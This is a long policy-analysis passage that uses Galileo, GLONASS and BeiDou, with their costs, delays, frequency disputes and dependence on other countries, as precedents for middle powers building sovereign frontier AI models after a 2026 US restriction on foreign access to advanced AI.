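Some Europeans take the directive as proof that America can and will cut off access to its AI. The French council wrote that the threat to European autonomy was "no longer a hypothesis". Others see a clumsy safety recall. The government acted on a reported flaw in a three-day-old product, Americans lost access too, and officials restored it once Anthropic had changed the safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicted that many allies would applaud the reversal, but called the whole approach volatile.

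The recall reading fits the motive better, because there is no sign that the United States wanted anything from Canada, Japan or any other ally when it issued the order. Some observers suspected that the order was aimed at Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier in the year over the military use of its models. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which applied to most Americans as well as to foreigners, count somewhat against that suspicion, since OpenAI had no such quarrel.

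But Lutnick's order covered only foreigners, whereas an ordinary recall would have covered every user. Americans lost the models as a side effect. Washington then refused Britain's request for an exemption and let American organisations have Mythos 5 back before any foreign government. Officials may have been thinking only about security, but they decided that foreigners should bear the burden.

The next denial would also look different under the two readings. If safety worries drive these orders, they will mostly affect new models in their first weeks, when customers depend on them least and can still use the previous model. A government trying to coerce an ally would instead wait until the ally relied on the service, cut off the older models too, and make sure that Americans kept their access. The June directive is good evidence that the United States will restrict new models over safety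 worries. It shows only two things about coercion, which are that the Commerce Department can act by letter in an afternoon and that an American company will comply.

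## What Galileo cost, why it was late and what Europe gained

Galileo is the closest precedent for a group of American allies building their own frontier AI model. When EU members approved Galileo's first phase in 1999, most of them belonged to NATO and GPS was already free. They still chose to pay for a second system that would do much the same job.

*The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, says Europe started Galileo because it wanted an independent system, expected it to make money, and hoped it would be the most advanced in the world. The expectation of making money caused the most trouble. Because of it, governments believed private investors would pay for most of the system, and lost years negotiating with companies that did not want the risk.

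### The plan of November 2000

In November 2000 the European Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €3.3 billion to build. It expected services to start in 2008 and thought the system attractive enough to need no public subsidy from 2007. The table compares the original plan with the results. The figures come from the auditors, except for the date when development ended, which comes from a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2018).

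| | Original plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | 2001–2005 | Ended December 2013 |
| Contract with a private operator | By the end of 2005 | Talks cancelled in 2007 |
| Launch of the full constellation | 2006–2007 | Still under way in 2016 |
| Start of services | 2008 | Initial services in December 2016 |
| Cost of development and testing | €1.1 billion | €2.1 billion |
| Cost of launching the constellation | €2.15 billion | €3.4 billion |
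| Total, with early studies | €3.33 billion | €5.58 billion |
| Public share of the total | €1.8 billion | All of it |

The costs in the right-hand column are estimates from 2007 and 2008 and exclude operating costs. By these estimates, the cost of building Galileo rose by two-thirds, but the public's share of it tripled.

Even the revised dates slipped. In 2007 the EU promised a complete constellation by 2013. At the end of 2013 it had four satellites in orbit that were built to operational standard. A receiver needs at least four in view to fix its position, and all four were in view of any one place for only part of the day.

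### Washington's objection to the encrypted signal

The US government tried to stop or change Galileo before Europe had built any of it. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers and asked them to pass on his concerns to the transport ministers, who were about to decide whether to go ahead. Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes the copy addressed to Belgium's defence minister. The Independent attributed the letter to Wolfowitz's superior, Donald Rumsfeld, but Wolfowitz signed it. The transport ministers failed to agree on 7 December, and a summit the following week postponed the decision until March. The letter may not have caused the delay, since several governments already had doubts about the money.

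His technical complaint was serious. M-code, the new encrypted GPS signal, has most of its power about 10 MHz above and below the civilian frequency, so that American forces can jam civilian signals in a war zone without losing their own. The Commission wanted to put Galileo's encrypted signal partly on top of M-code. If an enemy had obtained receivers for that signal, the Americans could not have jammed it without also jamming their own.

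In *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (Times Higher Education, 2002), the Commission replied that the United States did not own the frequencies and that international rules allowed Galileo to share them if it caused no interference. It said Europe would keep out hostile users by encrypting the signal and approving everyone who received it. The United States would therefore have had to trust Europe with the keys to a signal it could not safely jam, when Europe was building Galileo because it did not want to trust the United States in the same way.

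The Commission also described the encrypted service differently to Americans and Europeans. It assured the Americans that the service "would not be a military or even quasi-military service". But in the same set of papers, it warned European governments that without Galileo they would lose their autonomy in defence over the next 20 to 30 years. It also complained that one American company would not sell the chips for decoding encrypted GPS on their own, only complete receivers at 10 to 50 times the price, and that the Pentagon had declined to intervene. A Pentagon official reading these papers could reasonably have concluded that Galileo had a military purpose.

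### The agreement of June 2004

The Americans kept lobbying after EU governments approved Galileo's development in March 2002. Rumsfeld raised the subject with Britain's defence secretary that June, according to Hansard (2002), the British parliamentary record. The US ambassador in Ottawa wrote to four Canadian ministers about the overlay, and Scoop's *Cablegate* reproduces a cable reporting that Canada supported the American position. Another American cable describes talks in Rome in July 2003. The Italian official still thought a technical solution was possible, while the Americans insisted that an overlay would put lives at risk in a war.

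*Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004), a paper for a Washington think tank, reports that the United States first argued that a modernised GPS made Galileo unnecessary, then proposed that Galileo become a subordinate part of GPS. In 2003 it recognised that it could not stop determined Europeans and settled for making the two independent systems compatible. Lewis thinks the American appeals to defence ministers rested on a mistaken assumption, because in most European countries those ministers had little say outside military matters. He adds that such appeals often backfired when they seemed heavy-handed.

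The two sides signed an agreement on 26 June 2004. Europe moved its encrypted signal away from most of M-code's power, and most of the encrypted signal's own power is now about 15 MHz from the centre frequency. They agreed to use a common design for their future open signals and promised not to discriminate against each other's manufacturers. They also set up four working groups, one of which did classified work on keeping Galileo's signals from hostile users.

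The United States had wanted GPS to be the world's only standard but had to accept an independent European rival. It also adopted what Lewis calls the European signal structure for its own future satellites, so that manufacturers could build one receiver for both systems. The common signal structure looks more like a shared standard than a European victory, because by Lewis's account the Americans proposed the particular design.

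On the other reading, the United States won nearly everything it could still hope for. Lewis reports that the deal addressed each American concern about security and trade. In return, the United States stopped opposing a system it had already decided it could not prevent.

The second reading is stronger on military matters. The Commission had wanted an encrypted signal that would keep working in a crisis, even when other services were denied. After the agreement, American forces could jam that signal in a war zone and keep using M-code. But they still cannot degrade or switch off Galileo across Europe, as they once could with GPS. Europe therefore gained protection against a worldwide or continental denial of GPS, but the United States can still deny satellite navigation locally. When American officials ended Selective Availability, they said they intended to keep that ability.

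Galileo's signals, like those of GPS, can be switched off. European Sources Online reported in 2002 that a security board of member states would decide whether to withdraw them in a crisis. A small EU country using Galileo depends on a European decision instead of an American one, and has a voice in it but perhaps not a veto.

### The failed partnership

The EU planned to hire a private consortium that would build most of the constellation, run it and recover its money from customers. Governments wanted the consortium to pay at least two-thirds of the deployment cost. In 2003, governments set up a body called the Galileo Joint Undertaking to find a consortium.

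The auditors found that no existing public-private partnership resembled Galileo's. The companies would have had to charge for a service similar to one that GPS provided free. They would also have taken responsibility for an ESA design that used atomic clocks nobody had yet tried in space. Lawyers could find no established model for liability if a Galileo failure caused an accident. Britain had a partnership for military communications satellites, but the defence ministry was a guaranteed customer for that service.

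The new Joint Undertaking had little chance of solving these problems. It issued its tender documents within eight months of opening and hired outside advisers only afterwards. The bids contained no firm prices. In 2005 the two remaining bidders asked to merge, and the Joint Undertaking agreed, hoping for a better offer. That ended the competition. Nobody had estimated what ordinary public procurement would cost, so the Joint Undertaking had nothing to compare the single bid with.

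Official reports remained optimistic. Every year the Joint Undertaking postponed the contract by another twelve months without asking whether it was feasible. In June 2006 the Commission wrote that its chosen form of partnership, a concession, was the best solution for Galileo. Talks stalled a few months later, and in 2007 the EU took over the whole cost.

There was another quarrel over where the money would come from. The Commission wanted to use unspent EU farm funds, but Germany objected, as a French deputy noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 7308*. Governments settled the matter in November 2007.

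The companies may have been right to refuse. According to Lewis, consultants told the EU that Galileo would bring in about $13 billion between 2008 and 2020 and have a positive cash flow within three years of starting. It earned almost nothing directly, and the EU now gives away the high-accuracy service it had meant to sell. A public AI company of the kind Tan and colleagues propose could also struggle to earn revenue if good open-weight models remain free. It would be wise to check this before promising finance ministers that customers will pay.

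### National shares and missing budgets

Governments had already caused much of the delay before the partnership failed. They argued over military uses and private funding until March 2002, fifteen months after the planned decision. ESA's members then spent another year arguing over how much work each country's companies would get. Development began in May 2003, 29 months late. ESA calculated that this delay added €142 million to the cost.

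Part of that sum paid for a second test satellite, because Europe was in danger of losing its radio frequencies. International rules gave it five years from its application to have a satellite in orbit transmitting on them. The Commission's 2002 note gave the deadline as 13 February 2006. The first test satellite was launched on 28 December 2005, less than seven weeks before the deadline.

Earlier that year, work had stopped again in a dispute over which countries would host the headquarters and control centres. The compromise gave Germany and Italy a full control centre each, with further back-up equipment elsewhere. According to the auditors, the stoppage and the compromise together caused a delay of four and a half months and cost €103 million.

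Europe's leading space companies had formed a joint venture to build Galileo, and ESA had no other supplier. According to ESA reports quoted by the auditors, the venture chose subcontractors based on "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints rather than cost and schedule efficiency". In December 2007 ESA took over as main contractor and put the cost of the new arrangement at €350 million.

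The original budget was also too low. It was below the estimate from the programme's own early studies. It also had no explicit reserve, though space programmes typically need one of 10 to 40 per cent. Planners considered security late, and in 2004 new security requirements led to about 1,000 design changes and added an estimated €120 million to the cost.

The auditors largely blamed the Commission, which they said had left the programme "without a helmsman". That criticism is fair, but the Commission could hardly have steered governments that wanted different things. *Rapport d'information sur l'état du programme Galileo* (Deflesselles, 2009), a French parliamentary report, traces the delays to a split among member states over what Europe was trying to achieve in space. Leicht's plan for an AI lab tries to avoid this by putting researchers in charge and keeping officials out of the technical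 work. Galileo's governments, though, began bargaining over jobs and sites before the technical work had started.

Cost control improved after 2007, when a single body controlled the funding. A European Commission evaluation found that Galileo was within its legal budget limits at the end of 2016. The Commission was judging its own programme, and those limits were much higher than the original budget, but later audits do not describe another overrun on the earlier scale.

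### Clocks, a wrong orbit and a week's outage

Galileo also had technical failures. On 22 August 2014 a Russian-built Soyuz rocket put the first two satellites of the main production series into elongated orbits instead of circular ones, because cold helium had frozen a fuel line in the rocket's upper stage. Controllers used the satellites' fuel to improve the orbits but could not reach the planned orbit. Physicists later used the pair to test Einstein's prediction that clocks run slower in stronger gravity.

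By January 2017, a month after services began, nine of the 72 atomic clocks on the 18 satellites in orbit had failed. Each satellite carries four clocks and needs only one, and none had lost more than two, so users noticed nothing. The failures were still alarming because the satellites were new and others with similar clocks were waiting for launch. Engineers linked some of the failures to a possible short circuit and changed the clocks and how they operated them.

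A worse failure began on the ground on 11 July 2019, when equipment that calculates the satellites' time and orbits malfunctioned. The two control centres that governments had fought over in 2005 did not prevent a service outage. The satellites kept transmitting, but without fresh corrections their messages went out of date, and receivers could not rely on them for about a week.

Europe built Galileo partly in case it lost access to GPS, but most people never knew about Galileo's 2019 outage because their phones kept using GPS. A country that builds its own system still has good reason to keep using the foreign one, at least until its own has a long record of reliability.

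### Dependence on other countries' rockets

Europe had built its own launch rocket because of an American restriction. In 1974 NASA agreed to launch French and German communications satellites only on conditions that ruled out commercial use. The Cour des comptes' *Rapport public annuel 2019* (2019), from France's national auditors, says this convinced Europeans that they needed their own launcher. The result was the Ariane family. This episode is much better documented than the stories about GPS in India or Taiwan, and the restriction applied to close allies in peacetime.

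Galileo relied on Russian rockets for its test satellites and many of the later ones. Research Professional News' *Time to share cost of space launches, French auditors say* (2013) reported the auditors' complaint that the heavy Ariane 5 did not suit European missions well. Russia's smaller Soyuz was easier to fill, and from 2011 Europe launched it from its own base in French Guiana. An adapted Ariane 5 carried twelve Galileo satellites between 2016 and 2018.

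Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and two days later its space agency withdrew its staff from French Guiana in response to EU sanctions. Ariane 5 was about to retire and its successor, Ariane 6, was late. This left finished Galileo satellites on the ground with no European rocket to launch them. In 2024 the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch four from Florida, after agreeing with the US government on how to protect the secret equipment aboard. Ariane 6 launched its first pair of Galileo satellites in December 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission satisfied with EU space programme* reports that the Commission, in its evaluation of the programme, named the lack of a European launcher as a major factor in the delays.

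Galileo was meant to reduce Europe's dependence on America, but it came to need an American rocket, which nobody had planned for in 1999. This dependence did less harm than it might have because satellites already in orbit keep working for a decade or more, leaving time to find another supplier if one refuses to launch replacements. Owning a frontier model would offer similar protection for a shorter time. A lab with its own chips could keep running its current model through an export ban, but the model would go out of date much faster than a satellite.

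### The total bill

Published totals for Galileo's cost range from about €10 billion to more than €20 billion, mostly because they cover different things. Some include EGNOS, a European service that corrects GPS signals and warns of errors, mainly for aircraft. Others add Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation satellites.

*Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*, from ITS International, reports that France's Cour des comptes put the cost of Galileo and EGNOS from 1994 to 2020 at $14 billion (about €13 billion at the exchange rate of the time), including $11 billion (about €10 billion) for Galileo. The French auditors expected completion in 2021, thirteen years late. They sent their findings to the prime minister on 19 October 2015, according to the court's *La contribution de la France au programme Copernicus* (2016). IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute, attributes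 a total of €13 billion to the European Court of Auditors, and seems to have confused the two courts.

Galileo's cost can be checked against the EU's own budgets. The European Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2011) gives the budget for 2007 to 2013, and Agence Europe's *Massimiliano Salini regrets budget cuts in EU 2021-2027 space programme* reports a ceiling for 2021 to 2027.

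| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2007 | €1.94 billion | Galileo | European Court of Auditors |
| 2007–2013 | €3.4 billion | Galileo and EGNOS | European Commission |
| 2014–2020 | €7.1 billion | Galileo and EGNOS | European Parliamentary Research Service |
| 2021–2027 | €8 billion at most | Galileo | Agence Europe |

The first three lines come to €12.4 billion, close to the French total. The last line brings the cost to a little over €20 billion by the end of 2027, or about €700 million a year since 1999. The sum is approximate because the periods overlap slightly and the amounts mix prices from different years.

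Larger figures for the years before 2021 usually include Copernicus. Reillon (2017) counts more than €20 billion of EU and ESA money for Galileo and Copernicus together. The European Court of Auditors' *Use of the EU's space assets under scrutiny of Auditors* (2020) gives about €19 billion for Galileo, Copernicus and EGNOS to the end of 2020.

The common claim that Galileo cost three times its budget counts years of operation as well as construction. The French auditors compared an original $5 billion for Galileo and EGNOS with a total of $14 billion up to 2020. The cost of building Galileo had risen by two-thirds when the EU took over in 2007, and ended up higher still. Supporters of a sovereign AI model should expect the same confusion if their budgets leave out running costs, which could exceed training costs for a widely used model.

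### Accuracy and the number of users

Galileo most clearly benefits people who use it together with GPS. An average spot has roughly twelve of the 31 GPS satellites above the horizon, and a full Galileo constellation of 24 adds another nine. In a street where tall buildings hide two-thirds of the sky, a GPS-only receiver might pick up four satellites, just enough for a position. With both systems it would pick up about seven and could use those that give the best fix. Each system keeps its own time, so the receiver also needs either the difference between the two clocks or one more satellite to calculate it.

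In the open, where GPS alone is usually accurate to a few metres, most people would not notice the improvement. Farmers and surveyors can gain more from Galileo's High Accuracy Service, which has been free since January 2023. With a suitable receiver, it is designed to reduce horizontal error to about 20 cm after a few minutes. Some of them already paid private companies for corrections that are at least as good, so the free service only saves them money.

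EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, counts Galileo-enabled devices in the billions, which shows that chipmakers have accepted the system. That was far from certain in 2004. The count is much weaker evidence of what users gained, because nearly all these devices also receive GPS and few owners know which satellites they are using. EU law also helped adoption by requiring Galileo-compatible receivers in new car models since 2018, for automatic emergency calls, and in new smartphones since 2022, for locating emergency callers. American officials had worried about such rules, although these do not stop anyone from using GPS as well.

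### Economic forecasts

IRSEM cites a Commission forecast of economic gains of up to €90 billion over twenty years. Other official figures measure economic activity that relies on any satellite navigation system, which in 2011 mostly meant GPS. The European Commission (2011) estimated this activity at 6 to 7 per cent of GDP in Western countries, or €800 billion in the EU, and EU Monitor gives a later figure of about 10 per cent. These figures suggest what Europe might lose if every signal disappeared, and cannot be counted as income from Galileo.

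The European Court of Auditors (2021) found no reliable measurements of Galileo's benefits and concluded that the EU had no statistical framework for assessing them. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* reports that the Commission may have overestimated or underestimated the gains, and had not said clearly which benefits it wanted or by when. The auditors did see progress in getting Galileo into phones and cars.

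European industry gained orders and experience. In 2010 the Commission bought 14 satellites for €566 million from OHB, a fairly small German company, which gave Europe another maker of navigation satellites besides its two much larger ones. The orders benefited OHB and its suppliers, but they are also part of what taxpayers paid. Whether they were a net benefit depends on what the same engineers and money would otherwise have produced.

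### Independence and bargaining power

Galileo's open signal has given Europe a working alternative to GPS since 2016. Other services have been slower to become independent of GPS. EGNOS, which helps aircraft land, still corrects GPS signals. Its next version will also use Galileo and could run on Galileo alone if necessary, according to the Air and Space Academy's *European satellite navigation programs*.

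The encrypted service, the part of Galileo that governments most wanted for defence, is further behind. The EU declared a pilot version in 2016, but the full service was still in preparation in mid-2026. European forces that need a protected signal have had to keep using encrypted GPS, whose keys the US controls.

It is harder to say whether Galileo gave Europe any bargaining power. Lewis writes that in May 2000 the United States ended Selective Availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, partly because it feared the error would encourage rival systems such as Galileo. American officials denied this at the time, and the successful tests of regional jamming explain the date at least as well. If Lewis is right, a credible plan to build Galileo helped Europe get its largest improvement in accuracy before it had spent much on the system.

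The 2003 change in American policy is better evidence because it came after European governments had committed money. Even so, Europe mainly obtained American acceptance of Galileo, which it would not have needed without the project. Lewis reports no American promise to keep GPS available to Europe in a crisis.

Europe was lucky that GPS kept working while Galileo was delayed. If the United States had cut off GPS in 2010, eleven years after Galileo began, Europe would have had two test satellites and no service of its own. As it was, the delay mainly cost money and caused some embarrassment.

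## How Russia lost and rebuilt its system and China built one in stages

The Russian and Chinese programmes show what can happen in the decades after a government decides to build a system, though neither country was a middle power dealing with an ally. Russia completed a global system, let it collapse and paid to rebuild it. China ran two smaller systems before it had a global one.

### GLONASS and the three-year satellite

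The Soviet government approved GLONASS in 1976. The first launch, in October 1982, carried one satellite and two dummies because the other two weren't ready. According to the ILRS, an international network that tracks satellites with lasers, the Soviets originally planned to finish the system by 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up that year, only 12 satellites were working, and Russia did not reach the full 24 until December 1995.

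The satellites were designed to last three years, so Russia had to replace about eight a year to keep 24 working. That required nearly three Proton rocket launches a year, each carrying three satellites. But funding for the space programme fell by about 80 per cent between 1989 and 1999. After December 1995 Russia launched no replacements for at least three years, and by 2001 it had about six working satellites. A receiver needs four satellites above the horizon, but an average place on Earth then had about two.

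| Date | Working GLONASS satellites |
|---|---|
| End of 1991 | 12 |
| December 1995 | 24 |
| 2001 | About 6 |
| December 2007 | 13 |
| Early 2011 | 22 |
| Late 2011 | 24 |
| February 2024 | 24, with 2 more entering service |
| Early 2026 | 24, with 4 spares |

Russians who needed satellite navigation in those years could use GPS. Like Europe during Galileo's delays, Russia was lucky that GPS kept working.

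Vladimir Putin made restoring GLONASS a priority soon after he became president. Russia did this partly by building satellites that lasted longer. The GLONASS-M, first launched in 2003, had a design life of seven years, and the GLONASS-K, first launched in 2011, had a design life of ten. With ten-year satellites, Russia needs only two or three new ones a year.

The rebuilding was still slower than officials had promised. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the 2007 budget gave GLONASS 11.8 billion roubles, twice as much as the year before. It also reports that two launches that year could have raised the number of working satellites to 18, enough to cover Russia. After the December launch, only 13 were working. In December 2010 a rocket's upper stage, loaded with too much fuel, fell into the Pacific with three satellites aboard. ESA dates full coverage of Russia to 2010 and the complete constellation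 to 2011.

Russia spent about 140 billion roubles, or $4.7 billion, on the programme between 2001 and 2011. RIA Novosti's *Russia May Spend Almost $12 bln on Glonass in 2012-2020* (2012) describes a draft plan to spend another 346.5 billion roubles, and ESA gives the approved budget as 347 billion. The draft included 146.9 billion roubles to support the existing system, or about $550 million a year at the exchange rate of the time. Nine years of upkeep would therefore cost slightly more than the whole rebuilding, though inflation accounts for some of the difference. The figures for 2012-2020 are plans, and Russia may have spent less.

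Russia's experience suggests that a sovereign satellite system decays when funding stops, and decays faster when its satellites are short-lived. One case can't establish a rule, particularly when the state that built the system had collapsed. An AI lab that lost its funding could still run its last model, provided someone paid for the computers.

### Sanctions and an ageing fleet

Satellites need electronics that can withstand radiation in orbit, and Russia bought many of these parts abroad. Western governments restricted the exports after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In December 2014, Nikolay Testoyedov, who ran the company that makes the GLONASS satellites, said the restrictions had forced a change of plan. The company had meant to launch only two GLONASS-K satellites before moving to a more capable successor, the K2. It now intended to build nine more K satellites while it finished designing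 the K2.

That plan slipped as well. In 2015 Testoyedov expected the first K2 to fly by early 2018 and at least eleven more K satellites to be in orbit by 2020. The first K2 flew in August 2023. *GLONASS Status*, a Roscosmos presentation (Revniykh, 2024), shows only four K satellites and one K2 in the constellation in February 2024. The other 21 were GLONASS-Ms, a type Russia had stopped building in 2015.

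Russia had covered the gap with satellites it had already built. Nine finished GLONASS-M satellites were in storage when production ended, and Russia launched the last of them in November 2022, leaving none to cover further delays. Many of those already in orbit also worked well beyond their seven-year design life. Sanctions therefore did not put GLONASS out of service, and they may not explain the whole delay, since Russia had less reason to hurry while it had satellites in storage.

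From 2023 to 2025 Russia launched only three GLONASS satellites. A constellation of 24 needs about seven new ones every three years, even if each satellite lasts ten years. Launches have since become more frequent. The first since September 2025 took place on 24 August 2026, according to the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026). Another followed on 18 September, and *Glonass satellite in orbit* (Podvig, 2026) describes a third on 7 November. By then Russia had launched at most four of the six K satellites it had planned for 2025 and 2026.

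GLONASS had its full 24 satellites and four spares in early 2026, and its accuracy was 5.6 metres at best, according to Military Periscope's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GLONASS)*. In September the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, said the system was accurate to 8 metres and promised 2.8 metres in 2027, as reported by Dexter (2026) in *Российская спутниковая навигация станет почти в три раза точнее*. The 2027 target depends on a new generation of satellites, whose electronics Russia now has to make itself or obtain despite sanctions.

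GLONASS's worst failure since the restoration came from an operating error, not from sanctions or a lack of money. Early on 2 April 2014, Moscow time, the satellites began broadcasting wrong orbital data that controllers had sent them, and for about 11 hours receivers using GLONASS alone could get no reliable position. ESA notes that Russia monitored and controlled the system only from its own territory. Controllers therefore had to wait for each satellite to come within reach before they could correct it.

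### China's first system

China began work on BeiDou in 1994, two years before the missile tests near Taiwan that are said to have inspired it. The system started service in 2000 with two geostationary satellites, which each stay above a fixed point on the equator.

Two satellites were enough because a control station in China, rather than the user's terminal, calculated the position. The station sent a signal through the satellites, the terminal replied through both, and the station timed the replies. This gave the terminal's distance from each satellite, which placed it on the circle where two spheres centred on the satellites met. The station then used a stored map of ground heights to find the two points where that circle crossed the Earth's surface, one on each side of the equator. It chose the northern point, because its users were in the north, and sent the position back to the terminal.

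Since the station did all the timing, neither the satellites nor the terminals needed a precise clock. China could therefore put off making that clock, the most difficult component of a navigation satellite, and still have a service. The results were good enough for a ship or a truck.

They were much less useful for a fast aircraft or a missile. The signal had to make four trips of at least 36,000 km before the station could calculate a position, and two more to deliver it. That took about three-quarters of a second, in which an airliner flies nearly 200 metres. A terminal also had to transmit, which could reveal a soldier's position to an enemy, and the station could handle only so many requests at once. Dinerman's *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* called the system clumsy. Unlike GPS, the system also let its owner see and refuse each request, much as an AI company can with a hosted model.

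The two-way link's one advantage was that it could carry short text messages, which were useful to fishing boats and rescue teams outside telephone coverage. China has kept the feature in every later version, and according to People's Daily's *BeiDou Navigation Satellite System drives economic growth and social development* (2026), more than 450 million phone users have activated it.

### China's brief membership of Galileo

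In 2003 China agreed to join Galileo. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) calls the agreement a major coup for President Chirac's vision of a world less dominated by the United States. China promised €200 million. Times Higher Education's *China and Europe* reports that €70 million of this was for Galileo's development phase, and the rest would come later through the private operator, which never came into being. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, a journal article, puts the promise at €230 million or more.

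Europe would have received little of this as cash. SpaceNews reported in 2006 that China would spend almost all of the €200 million at home, on ground installations for Galileo and on its own navigation industry. China deposited only €5 million. It also agreed to supply search-and-rescue equipment for four Galileo test satellites and sent three experts to the Brussels office that managed the programme.

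That office closed at the end of 2006. Its successor, which was to own Galileo and manage the encrypted government service, had no place for a country outside Europe. "We felt that we were not treated equally," Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Christian Science Monitor. Eric Hagt, an American space analyst, told the newspaper that this treatment "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead".

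It may have done, but it did not start the programme. China began work on its second system in 2004, the same year it formally joined the Galileo office. A European official told SpaceNews that the Chinese regarded Galileo as commercial business and their own system as a strategic interest. China probably wanted both, and would have built its own system even if Europe had offered it a seat.

Europe had good reasons to keep China out of the encrypted service, and the United States had objected from the beginning that the partnership would indirectly help China's armed forces. Europe's mistake was to accept China as a shareholder before deciding what a shareholder could see. Leicht's plan for an AI lab has a similar weakness, since it would sell some countries guaranteed access without full voting rights. The founders would need to decide at the start what those countries could never have,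 because a disappointed partner can leave with what it has learned.

### The dispute over frequencies

In 2006 China told European governments that it would put its own military signal on the frequencies reserved for Galileo's encrypted service. Europe would then be unable to jam BeiDou without losing its own signal. Europe's early plans for Galileo had posed the same problem for the Americans. SpaceNews gives the example of a threat to a dam or nuclear plant, during which security officials might want to block the Chinese signal while their own teams kept using Galileo's.

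China's overlap with Europe's frequency broke no rule, and Europe had made the same argument for its own plan in 2002. Europe failed to get China to move to another frequency at a meeting in California in December 2008, according to The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese*. Shen thought that Europe would have to offer compensation, and that China shouldn't trade the frequency at all if it had unique military value. Some Western analysts suspected revenge, including Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, who described the overlap in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* as China holding a grudge. A simpler explanation is that China wanted the military advantage Europe had once sought.

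Europe was also in a weak position because it was late. It had reserved the frequencies but had only test satellites in orbit, while China was ready to launch. In March 2009, a Chinese representative told a conference in Munich that China hoped for an agreement before its next launch but couldn't wait for one.

### From imported clocks to Chinese ones

China's second system worked like GPS, with receivers that calculate their own positions from satellite signals without transmitting. Its satellites therefore needed atomic clocks. SpaceNews reported in 2006 that China was interested in buying them in Europe, where a Swiss company, Temex, was making the clocks for Galileo. Temex didn't reply when asked whether it had sold any to China.

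The third system's satellites carry Chinese rubidium and hydrogen clocks. *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2022) says China developed "100 percent" of BeiDou's core components, including memory chips, processors and amplifiers. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but China clearly had a dependable supply of parts, since it launched 30 satellites on 18 rockets in less than three years.

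China's engineers also knew early that they might have to make their own space components, because American export rules had kept most American ones out of China since the late 1990s. Russia had no such warning, and it designed its new satellites around imported parts that it later lost access to. A middle power building an AI model with American chips would be closer to Russia's position, unless it could stockpile enough chips or find another supplier.

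### Regional service, then global

The Chinese government's white paper of June 2016, reprinted in GPS World's *Chinese BeiDou plans outlined in new white paper* (2016), sets out the three stages. The last row also includes later results.

| System | Work began | Service began | Satellites | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou-1 | 1994 | 2000 | 2, then a third in 2003 | China |
| BeiDou-2 | 2004 | 2012 | 14 | Asia-Pacific |
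| BeiDou-3 | 2009 | 2020 | 30 | Global |

BeiDou-2 covered a large region with only 14 satellites because ten of them always stayed over the Asian side of the planet. Five of the ten were geostationary. The other five were in inclined orbits that also take a day, so from the ground each seems to move north and south in a figure of eight over the same part of the world. If all 14 had been in orbits like those of GPS, users would often have had too few in view.

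The service covered an area from the Persian Gulf to Fiji, with an accuracy of 10 metres. China kept improving the service while preparing the next stage. In 2016 it launched two backup satellites, and the accuracy improved to 8 metres, according to the China Satellite Navigation Office.

The other four BeiDou-2 satellites circled the Earth in medium orbits. They helped the regional service only when they passed over the region, but they gave China experience with the kind of satellite that a global system needs. BeiDou-3 has 24 of these, plus six in high orbits to strengthen the service over Asia. China launched the first experimental BeiDou-3 satellite in 2015, began launching the main series in November 2017 and had 19 in orbit by the end of 2018. It completed the constellation in June 2020.

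Global coverage made it harder for China to send its satellites the regular corrections they need, because a station in China cannot reach a satellite over Brazil. BeiDou-3 satellites exchange measurements and data with one another, so a Chinese station can reach a distant satellite through a nearer one. Russia's 11-hour failure in 2014 shows the value of these links, which let controllers correct a mistake without waiting for each satellite to come back into range.

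The white papers describe the three stages as a strategy that China followed from the beginning. But the 2016 version says the government formulated it "gradually", so the dates of the first two stages may look neater now than they did at the time. The 2020 date is better evidence of good planning, because China published it in advance and met it, though with 30 satellites instead of the 35 it had announced.

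### Costs and users

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what BeiDou cost. Press reports in 2020 often put it at around $10 billion but gave no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as a guess. The 2022 white paper values China's satellite navigation and location industry at 470 billion yuan in 2021. Like the European figures, this total includes business that relies on GPS.

Adoption in China is close to complete. In the first half of 2026, more than 98 per cent of new phones could use BeiDou, and nearly 42 million terminals outside the consumer market used it, according to Xinhua's *Non-consumer BDS terminals rise 27 pct to nearly 42 million in China* (2026). Government rules account for some of this. From 2013, the transport ministry required BeiDou receivers in some commercial vehicles, starting with long-distance coaches and trucks carrying dangerous goods in nine provinces.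 By the end of 2021, more than 7.8 million road transport vehicles had one.

China had to do less to get BeiDou into phones. International chipmakers now support BeiDou in their standard chips, as they did with GLONASS after Russia threatened to tax imported devices that could use only GPS. Nearly all phones that receive BeiDou also receive GPS, as do those that receive Galileo.

BeiDou's use abroad is harder to judge, because most of the figures come from Chinese state media. People's Daily reports that BeiDou products are used in more than 140 countries and regions, and its examples include a Chinese company surveying for oil in Saudi Arabia. A country can buy such products without relying on BeiDou for anything important. Xinhua also reports that export volumes are falling while prices rise. Cambodia's telecommunications minister said BeiDou is valuable as one of several systems that together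 make positioning more reliable. Most foreign customers probably see it the same way.

### Did the stages lower the risk?

The second finding to test is that a useful regional stage lowers the risk of a global programme. If China had cancelled BeiDou after 2012, it would still have had a working system across Asia, including the places where it was most likely to fight. Galileo had no such stage, and cancelling it even in 2013 would have left Europe with almost nothing.

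Building in stages was slow. China took 26 years from its first work on BeiDou to global service, while Galileo took 17 to reach initial services despite its quarrels. China also had to develop three generations of satellites, and the first generation's terminals were of little use with the later ones except for messaging.

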